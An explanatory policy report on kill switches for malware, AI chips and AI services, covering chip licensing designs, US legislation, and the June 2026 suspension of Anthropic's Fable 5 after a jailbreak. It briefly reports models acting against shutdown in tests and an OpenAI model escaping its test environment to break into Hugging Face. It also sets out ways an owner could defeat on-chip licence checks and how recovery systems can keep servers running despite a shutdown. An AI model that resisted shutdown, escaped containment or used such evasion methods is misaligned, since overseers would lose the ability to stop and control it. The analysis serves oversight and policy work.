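Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. He bought the address for about $10 to count infections, then learned that the malware shut itself down whenever the address responded. New copies that reached it stopped encrypting files and spreading, but files that were already encrypted stayed encrypted.

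Whoever wrote the malware probably hadn't intended to give anyone a kill switch. Hutchins's explanation was that the check was meant to detect researchers, who often study malware on an isolated computer that answers every web request. A reply from an address that didn't exist would have been a sign that somebody was watching. Whatever the reason, the check required no key, and anyone could have used it by registering the address for $10.

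WannaCry's kill switch was also fragile. The malware stopped only while a particular web address replied, unlike a system with an expiring licence, which stops when the signal disappears. Attackers used a botnet to flood the address with traffic, apparently hoping to knock it offline and let the infections resume. Some companies blocked the address as suspicious, which put them at risk because their own infected machines could not get the reply. Within days, researchers found altered versions that used a different address or had no such check.

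### Emotet's last update

Emotet began as a program for stealing banking details and became a service that installed other criminals' malware. Its operators controlled it through several layers of servers and regularly sent new versions to the infected computers. US authorities counted about 1.6 million of these computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled the Emotet malware. Germany's federal police then used Emotet's own update channel to deliver a version that contacted only police-controlled servers and was set to remove itself on 25 April. The three-month wait gave owners of infected computers time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed, which the police update would not remove.

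The police had turned the criminals' update channel into a kill switch. It reached machines whose owners might never have responded to a warning, but the police were also changing software on people's computers in many countries without asking each owner. A mistake like CrowdStrike's could have crashed those computers, and the owners would not have known whom to call. The update removed Emotet, but its operators still knew how to rebuild it. New versions began to appear in November 2021, at first on computers already infected with the malware TrickBot.

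## Can an AI chip carry an off switch that its owner cannot remove and an attacker cannot use?

Engineers have designed switches that come close to meeting both requirements, but nobody is known to have built one into an AI chip. The most detailed design would make it very expensive for an owner to unlock thousands of chips. A thief who stole its signing key could keep chips running but could not use the key to stop them. However, every chip would need regular permission from an outside authority, and would stop if that authority lost its keys. In December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a milder measure that would require location checks on exported chips.

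### Why governments want a say over exported chips

The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to be confident that exported chips won't reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Smugglers make that difficult. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000.

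CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for tracking, gives an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. The figure is rough because nobody can count smuggled goods directly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Prosecutors have brought cases, and in March 2026 they indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

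Another reason some researchers want control over chips is that governments might want to stop them everywhere in an emergency, including those of lawful customers. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) imagines a leading AI company discovering that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Petrie also builds on earlier reports from two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, to argue that an off switch would help against theft and diversion.

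### Four mechanisms and two attackers

An off switch has to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip, along with time, laboratory equipment and spare chips to practise on. It also has to withstand someone who never touches the chip but holds the signing key, such as a thief, or a government that holds it lawfully and uses it to pressure another country.

| Mechanism | Stored on the chip | What gets a signature | Without contact | Status in late 2026 |
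|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disable command | The authority's public key | An order to stop | The chip keeps running | Nvidia says its chips have none |
| Expiring licence | The authority's public key, a random number and a usage allowance | The chip's random number, signed by the authority | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | Design only |
| Location check | The chip's own private key | A server's random number, signed by the chip | The chip keeps running, but nobody can confirm where it is | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 |
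| Programmable secure enclosure | The chip's own private key and a set of rules | The chip's claims about its own work | Depends on the rules | Design only |

### A command to switch off

A remote disable command would be a signed order for a particular chip to shut down. But a chip that never receives the order keeps running, so a smuggler can defeat the switch by keeping his data centre offline. Petrie rejects this mechanism because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach shielded chips in unknown places.

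The shutdown command would reach lawful customers, who have no reason to hide, more reliably than smugglers. Lawful customers would therefore bear most of the risk of a wrongful shutdown, while the smugglers the switch was meant to stop could escape it.

If the authorities know where a data centre is and can control the building, they can cut its power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders could confirm that the power is off from the site's electricity use, from what they know of its backup generators, and perhaps by thermal imaging. Cutting the power also stops any other important computing in the building, so the paper recommends housing AI chips separately. An attacker cannot trigger this kind of shutdown remotely with a stolen key, but the authorities cannot use it on a hidden data centre.

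### A licence that runs out

Petrie's design makes silence stop the chip. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across it. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while it has permission:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to the authority, probably through its owner.
2. The authority signs the number with its private key and sends the result back as a licence.
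3. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into the circuit, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops doing its job when the allowance reaches zero.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Suppose a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and each block took two licences a day for five years. They would use about 3.7 × 10^13 of the 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers, so a new number would have about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching an old one.

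The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, so the chip would arrive unable to work, whereas one of Zittrain's captured tanks might have run for months. But a data centre restarting after a power cut would also need new licences before its chips could do anything, and it would have to wait for them if the network were down too.

A licence does not reveal where the chip is. A shell company in Malaysia could forward requests from chips in Shenzhen and send the licences back to them. Petrie leaves open how the authority would decide whom to license, but the authority would need inspections or a location check to know when to refuse a licence.

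Redesigning chips takes years, so Petrie had earlier proposed a version that could run on existing ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) puts the licence check in the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The chip needs three features:

- It must refuse firmware without a valid signature.
- It must prevent the owner from going back to an older version that lacks the check.
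- It must have protected memory that survives a power cut.

Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, and Petrie thought that chips with them might support licensing within a year. But the firmware is a single point of failure. An owner with expensive equipment might bypass it, although he might struggle to repeat the attack reliably on thousands of chips.

### The owner at the workbench

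An attacker usually needs to find only one gap, while the defender has to close them all. The security blocks are meant to reverse this, because the owner must get past thousands of them without breaking the circuits they control. Suppose he has to alter 10,000 blocks, and each alteration has a 99.9 per cent chance of working without damage. The chance that all of them succeed is

*0.999^10,000*

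or about 1 in 22,000. If he improves to 99.99 per cent, the chance rises to 37 per cent. The protection therefore depends heavily on how difficult each alteration is, and nobody can measure that until somebody builds the chip.

Petrie gives reasons to expect that an owner would have difficulty removing the off switch. The owner could try to cut and rewire circuits with a focused ion beam, but the common gallium type is too coarse for the tiny features of advanced AI chips. The owner could also try to make a block skip its check with a brief voltage or laser pulse, but such pulses are unreliable, and thousands of separate circuits would have to be disrupted. Reading the chip's memory would not help, because the main design stores a public key and no secrets. The owner might instead rewrite the software to use only parts of the chip that no block controls, so the designers would have to check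 the whole layout for ways around the blocks.

The blocks take up little space on the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

The calculation above also assumes that the owner must attack each block separately. If all the blocks share a flaw, finding it once could let the owner unlock every chip. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. For that kind, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. A monthly licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie allows for 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. He estimates that an owner who had recorded them all would need 2^25 guesses to forge the next licence, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

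That estimate is too high if the block chooses new bits after each failed attempt. The owner would know each bit with probability one half, and would guess half of the rest correctly. He would therefore get each bit right with probability 3/4, and all 50 with probability

*0.75^50*

or about 1 in 1.8 million. With a one-second delay for each request and another for each check, he would succeed after about six weeks on average. He would still have to do this for every block of that kind, on a chip that was already five years old.

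Petrie aims to stop people from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, so one broken chip would not count as a failure. His main opponent is a secret private project with $1 billion to spend, or $100,000 per chip at that scale. He treats resisting a state as a more ambitious goal. A state might have people inside the chip factory who could add a way around the blocks. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to look for changes, but the buyers would have to trust whoever did this.

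Other researchers doubt that the field is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls Petrie's design for a hardware kill switch the most detailed so far, but describes hardware enforcement as "largely theoretical". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says operating licences probably require manufacturers to harden the chips, and warns that mechanisms that can resist adversaries may be hard to design. These criticisms don't identify a fatal flaw in the blocks, but no independent team has had a working chip to attack.

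Even if manufacturers adopted the blocks, older chips would remain in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had the blocks, chips without them would provide half the total after ten months and a sixteenth after 40 months.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues against stopping the whole chip, because not every threat calls for a complete halt and a halt would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes slowing AI work instead, and only when necessary. Wrongful use of the mechanism would then do less harm, but a slowed chip might still finish a dangerous job.

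### When somebody steals or loses the signing key

The two kinds of switch fail in nearly opposite ways:

| Event | Disable command | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | He can stop every chip he can reach | He can keep chips running, including smuggled ones |
| The authority loses every copy | Nobody can order a stop | Every chip stops for good as its allowance runs out |
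| The network fails | Chips run on and can't receive a stop order | Chips stop unless the connection returns in time |
| The authority abuses its power | It can stop chips immediately | It can refuse new licences and wait |

An expiring licence is safer against a thief who wants to cause a sudden, worldwide shutdown. But an attacker may be able to cause a slower one without the key, by keeping the licensing service offline until every chip's allowance runs out. He could also destroy the key and every backup, which Petrie notes would disable the chips permanently.

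Longer licences protect customers from an interruption but delay a justified stop. Suppose each licence covers a week's work and the owner tops it up every day. The chip always has at least six days of work left, so a five-day outage does not stop it. An authority that wants to stop the chip also has to wait at least six days, unless the owner turns it off.

Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups of the key in several places. Each backup makes loss less likely but gives thieves another target. He also suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence. This has the opposite effect from requiring several signatures on a stop order, because here the parties must agree to keep the chip running. If three of five key holders must sign, any three can stop the chip by refusing. If all five must sign, one unreachable holder can block a renewal.

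If the key holders were governments, a rule requiring every signature would let any one of them stop the others' chips by refusing to sign. If any single signature were enough, a government could keep licensing its own chips after all the others had agreed to stop. Requiring more than one signature, but not all of them, would at least prevent any government from doing either alone.

Wiring the public key permanently into the chip prevents an owner from replacing it with his own, as the intruders did in Juniper's firewalls. But it also prevents the authority from replacing the key if the matching private key is stolen. Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips, so a thief could unlock only some of them.

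### Measuring where a chip is

A location check times a reply, as a heart implant could do to tell whether a doctor's programmer was near. Here a server at a known place sends the random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

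*d = 200 · t / 2*

so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres. Cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign, so it is usually much nearer than this limit. A smuggler might use radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious server would set the limit at 1,500.

As with the implant, a delayed reply can make the chip seem farther away, but never nearer, because the chip can't sign a number it hasn't received. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. The method is much harder to use in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, because the chip would have to sign and reply in under two milliseconds.

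All this depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. If the owner can copy the key, he can put it on a computer in Malaysia and have that computer answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tamper resistance is therefore a problem here too, and this chip must store a secret, which a chip under an expiring licence need not do.

CAIS Action Fund says the check can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A single server could confirm that only if the round trip took no more than about 0.8 milliseconds. Several servers can narrow the location further by combining their distance limits, if the connections are fast and direct. Transformer reports an estimate that 100 to 500 servers near major data centres would be enough, at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and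 are easy to fake.

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, and Nvidia already sells related software. Its Fleet Intelligence service relies on a program that customers install on their servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's location software estimates where chips are from chip data and network delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the installed program can only read data, and that it can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from Nvidia's two newest generations but not from the H100's.

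The service was voluntary at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to join. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as neoclouds. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also planned to inspect customers' sites. The company had not said how it would punish customers who refused.

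Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip. If a smuggler removes the program, Nvidia may notice that the chip has stopped reporting, but the chip keeps working. A licensing authority could stop smuggled chips by renewing a chip's licence only after it passes a location check. But this would also stop lawful chips whenever a slow connection made them fail the check.

### Programmable enclosures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more general device, called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor could enforce rules on the AI chip and sign claims about that chip's work. Devices could also exchange these claims to jointly verify a job spread across many chips.

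If someone tried to open the case, sensors would make the device erase its secrets, including its private signing key. The manufacturer could also have the device burn out many microscopic fuses, which would ruin the AI chip. Some nuclear weapons have a similar defence, but false alarms would be harder to accept in a data centre with thousands of chips, which might lose several each year to rough handling or faulty sensors. Erasing only the key would cost less if the manufacturer had a safe way to install a new one.

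The guarantee processor could enforce its rules without a network connection. Whether the chip kept running after losing contact would depend on those rules, which might include an expiring licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the hardware into new chips and adding it to existing ones, but FlexHEG remains a proposal.

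This flexibility creates a security risk. Somebody must be able to change the rules, and an attacker who gained that ability could do more than stop the chip. He might allow forbidden work, or block only a competitor's work. A fixed licence check gives an attacker fewer options, but its designers have to decide years in advance what the authority will need to control.

### The Chip Security Act

The American bill that has come closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, addresses chip location but does not include an off switch. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, though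 Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote.

Huizenga offered a revised text for the annual defence bill in June, as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. It can be any of the following:

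- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements by a US-based company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- a location check based on signal delay
- another method that the department finds convincing

The department may also require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering. It can waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness, but only after meeting other national security and market conditions and giving Congress 30 days' notice. The rules don't apply to chips inside the United States.

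The bill says that nothing in it may be construed to direct the department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or change its behaviour outside an approved area. The clause means that the Act does not order the department to require a kill switch, but it does not prohibit manufacturers from building one. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause also does not change the department's other enforcement powers, so any limit on those would have to come from other laws.

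The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that an earlier version of the bill would have ordered a study of additional mechanisms, including reduced performance or a kill switch. The June text still orders studies of ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, but does not name a kill switch among them. It also requires the department to examine whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities.

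Industry groups told Congress in 2025 that tracking was burdensome and needed a thorough feasibility review first. Supporters reply that it can use software and identity checks that Nvidia's chips already have. The demonstration on H100s supports them on basic feasibility, but it doesn't show how the system would perform against smugglers or across many countries' networks. Software that only measures location would give an attacker much less power than a kill switch would. The channel that updates this software still needs protection, because an attacker might use it to install more harmful software.

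Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them. She also notes that lawmakers extended the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year, and that stronger ones might not be required until about four years after enactment.

**As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law.** The Senate's version of the defence bill included it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet published or passed that package, but it has passed a defence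 bill every year for half a century.

A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without moving any hardware, and the chips there would pass every check. The Commerce Department's rules on such remote access, introduced on 19 November 2026, depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

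## How would an AI service be shut down, and who could misuse that power?

An AI company can usually cut off its customers within hours. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within five hours of receiving a letter from the US government. To stop a model completely, a company also has to end running programs, disable the software that restarts them and sometimes get help from whoever owns the data centre. A thief with an administrator's account could misuse these powers, as could a government that acts without clear rules or a company that persuades officials a rival's model is dangerous.

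### The steps of a shutdown

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. In a commercial service, many servers each run a copy of the model. An entry point receives each request, checks the customer's account and passes the request to a server. Some customers use agents, programs that call the model repeatedly and act on its answers, for example by editing files, sending e-mails or placing orders.

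A full shutdown works inwards from the customers to the hardware:

| Step | Who can do it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | The AI company, and cloud platforms that resell the model | Work already under way |
| Revoke accounts and credentials | The AI company, and other firms whose systems the agents use | Access passes that haven't expired |
| Stop running jobs | The AI company's engineers | Programs that agents started elsewhere |
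| Disable automatic recovery | Whoever controls the record of what should be running | Backup systems with their own record |
| Cut the network and power | The data centre's operator | Copies in other buildings |
| Confirm the stop | The company, auditors or inspectors | Copies nobody knows about |

Refusing new requests is the quickest step, but a service may receive them through several routes. Customers can reach Anthropic's models through its website and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An agent on a customer's computer stalls when the model stops responding. An agent running inside the AI company's service might not use these public routes, in which case engineers have to stop it separately.

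Agents often hold passwords or digital passes for other systems, such as a customer's e-mail. The AI company can close the customer's account but can't cancel a pass that another firm issued. Many systems accept a pass until it expires without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. A pass that lasts an hour could therefore work for up to an hour after it is revoked.

Some companies sell tools for shutting down AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the tool can presumably block only credentials it has some control over. Halting only one request, session or agent spares other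 users, but the operator has to know which agent is causing the trouble.

Stopping the model also doesn't stop everything an agent has started. If the agent scheduled a program to copy a database every night, that program will keep running without the model. Shutdown doesn't recall e-mails the agent has already sent, and payments may be as hard to reverse as Knight Capital's trades.

### Keeping the servers from coming back

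A data centre's recovery software compares the programs actually running with a record of what should be running, and replaces any that are missing. Suppose the record calls for 200 copies of a model. An engineer stops 20 copies a minute, and the software replaces each one after two minutes. At any moment only

*20 · 2 = 40*

copies are down, and the other 160 keep answering. He could carry on all night without getting any further.

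He has to change the record first. If he sets the number to zero, the same software will normally stop all 200 copies. But there may be more than one record. A second data centre may take over when the first stops responding, or an automatic process may restore the old settings from a stored file. Engineers need to list these mechanisms before an emergency and practise disabling them together.

An attacker with the same access could also set the number to zero, and would then try to lock the engineers out so they couldn't set it back to 200.

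Cutting the network stops a model from affecting anything outside the building. It also cuts off engineers who work remotely, unless they have a separate connection. Cutting the power stops the model, along with other work in the building, and erases temporary memory that investigators might want. Engineers still have to change the old record, because the servers may start up and read it when the power returns.

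To confirm that the service has stopped, they can send test requests, count the copies still running and check whether traffic and electricity use have fallen. These checks can show that every known copy has stopped, but they cannot rule out other copies.

A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says some models have acted against shutdown in controlled tests, so the switch must not depend on the model's cooperation. The shutdown controls should run on separate machines, under accounts that neither the model nor its agents can use.

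Customers may suffer most from a shutdown. A software firm might lose a few days' work, while a hospital that had built the model into its daily routine would immediately need another way to treat patients. The AI company can reduce the harm by switching customers to an older model, but only if that model doesn't share the fault and there are enough chips to run it. Software that customers tested with one model may also behave differently with another.

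### Copies beyond reach

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run their own copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Copies made from published or stolen weights don't depend on the company's accounts or servers, so only the people who control the new servers, or authorities who find the building that houses them, can stop those copies. A chip with an expiring licence might stop some of them, but nobody is known to have built one.

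Protecting the weights from theft also protects the company's ability to stop the model. The company can limit access to the weights to a few administrators, require two of them to approve any copying, and restrict how much data can leave the servers. Keeping fewer copies also makes it easier to confirm that all of them have stopped.

These precautions can slow a shutdown if the same people and rules govern both. Requiring a second approval makes it more likely that the stop comes too late, as with any override that needs several key holders. The delay would be especially harmful if somebody had to cut the network because a thief was copying the weights.

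Engineers can stop the servers without being able to read or copy the weights. The company can let one engineer on duty order a stop, but require two people to act together to copy the weights or restart the service. A thief who took over the engineer's account could then cause an outage but couldn't steal the model. The company still has to limit how many people can order a stop, because each of their accounts gives a thief another way to stop the service.

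### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon reported it to the government on the night of 11 June.

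The main events of the next day come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in Washington time:

- **Morning:** An official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- **1 p.m.:** A source at Anthropic says the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models.
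- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lost access to Fable 5.

Accounts differ on whether the government ordered a shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that the administration ordered both models disabled worldwide. But Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the government's letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Bloomberg reports that Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter.

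Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone, including Americans. The letter did not order a general shutdown, but officials had asked for one by phone that day, and Anthropic says that shutting down for everyone was the only way it could comply with the letter.

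Two law firms' accounts of these events conflict with other evidence. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) attaches the 90-minute deadline to the letter, but the source at Anthropic says it was given in the phone call, more than four hours earlier. The earlier time fits better, since Anthropic says the letter took effect immediately. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) says there was no written order, but Bloomberg obtained a copy of it.

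The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. The AI Daily Brief reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to taking the model down. By that account, he declined to withdraw the model immediately, but that doesn't mean he refused to fix the problem. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that White House officials called the controls a last resort.

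Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the jailbreak was. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce that demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. The government has not published its own assessment. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from attackers. One of the models that could find the same flaws was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the American government could hardly have had it withdrawn by letter.

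### An export licence as an off switch

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited both a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries including China and Russia and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But the restriction covered foreigners from every country, including American allies.

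It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The rules treat giving technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A Fable user receives neither the weights nor the source code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a model that imitates Fable. But the department has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

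Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible and thinks the case is clearest for weights. But users never receive the weights, so controlling only those would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

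Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issues these letters, told a House hearing that they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments do review export licence applications. One department could therefore send the letter without anyone else's agreement, which made it both fast and easy to misuse.

### What the suspension disrupted

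Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though it doesn't say how many had used it in its first few days. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Partners who had been using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost that tool as well.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 again to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The cloud platforms had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect them.

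Anthropic says a new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so some customers are still affected.

This shutdown cut off access to the models. Anthropic could bring them back, so it had evidently kept the weights. A mistaken shutdown would have done much more harm if the government had required Anthropic to delete the weights.

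### How someone could misuse the power

Fable 5 was taken offline without anyone stealing a key. CEPA, a policy institute, objects that this happened within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, even though the government had reviewed the model before launch. Amazon, which reported its findings to officials, invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also contacted officials. There is no evidence that Amazon exaggerated its findings, but a dishonest competitor could learn from the episode that a frightening report may take a rival's product offline for weeks.

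Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks says the dispute played no part in the decision, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Without published criteria, people outside the government can't tell whether such a decision was made for security or political reasons.

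After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other AI companies may seek government approval for their models even if no law requires it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Afterwards, Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

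Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much new capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Officials could order a shutdown when a jailbreak's score passes a set threshold. Anthropic has an interest in how severely narrow jailbreaks are scored, so others would need a say in setting the scale.

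### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. Under Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to comply if it met three conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
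- It makes the system available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The third condition is ambiguous for new models. If "such technology" means AI of this size in general, a large company is covered from the day it releases a model. If it means the particular system, Fable 5 would not have counted in 2026 because it earned nothing in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security could settle this, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

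Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures for less serious risks, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't exempt infrastructure from a stop.

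The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction
- the AI behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
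- the AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last two require no actual harm, so the government could act early. They also give it wide discretion, because AI systems often do things their developers didn't intend.

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Fable suspension and to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the bill would cover either case. OpenAI could argue that its incident happened during structured testing, and the government could answer that the test ended when the model escaped. In the Fable case, people had persuaded a model to help with something its safeguards should have blocked, which is not clearly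 a covered incident. The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practical, and confirm compliance. The department would then check, for example by inspecting the site. Preserving the weights makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse, but the company must still guard them against theft.

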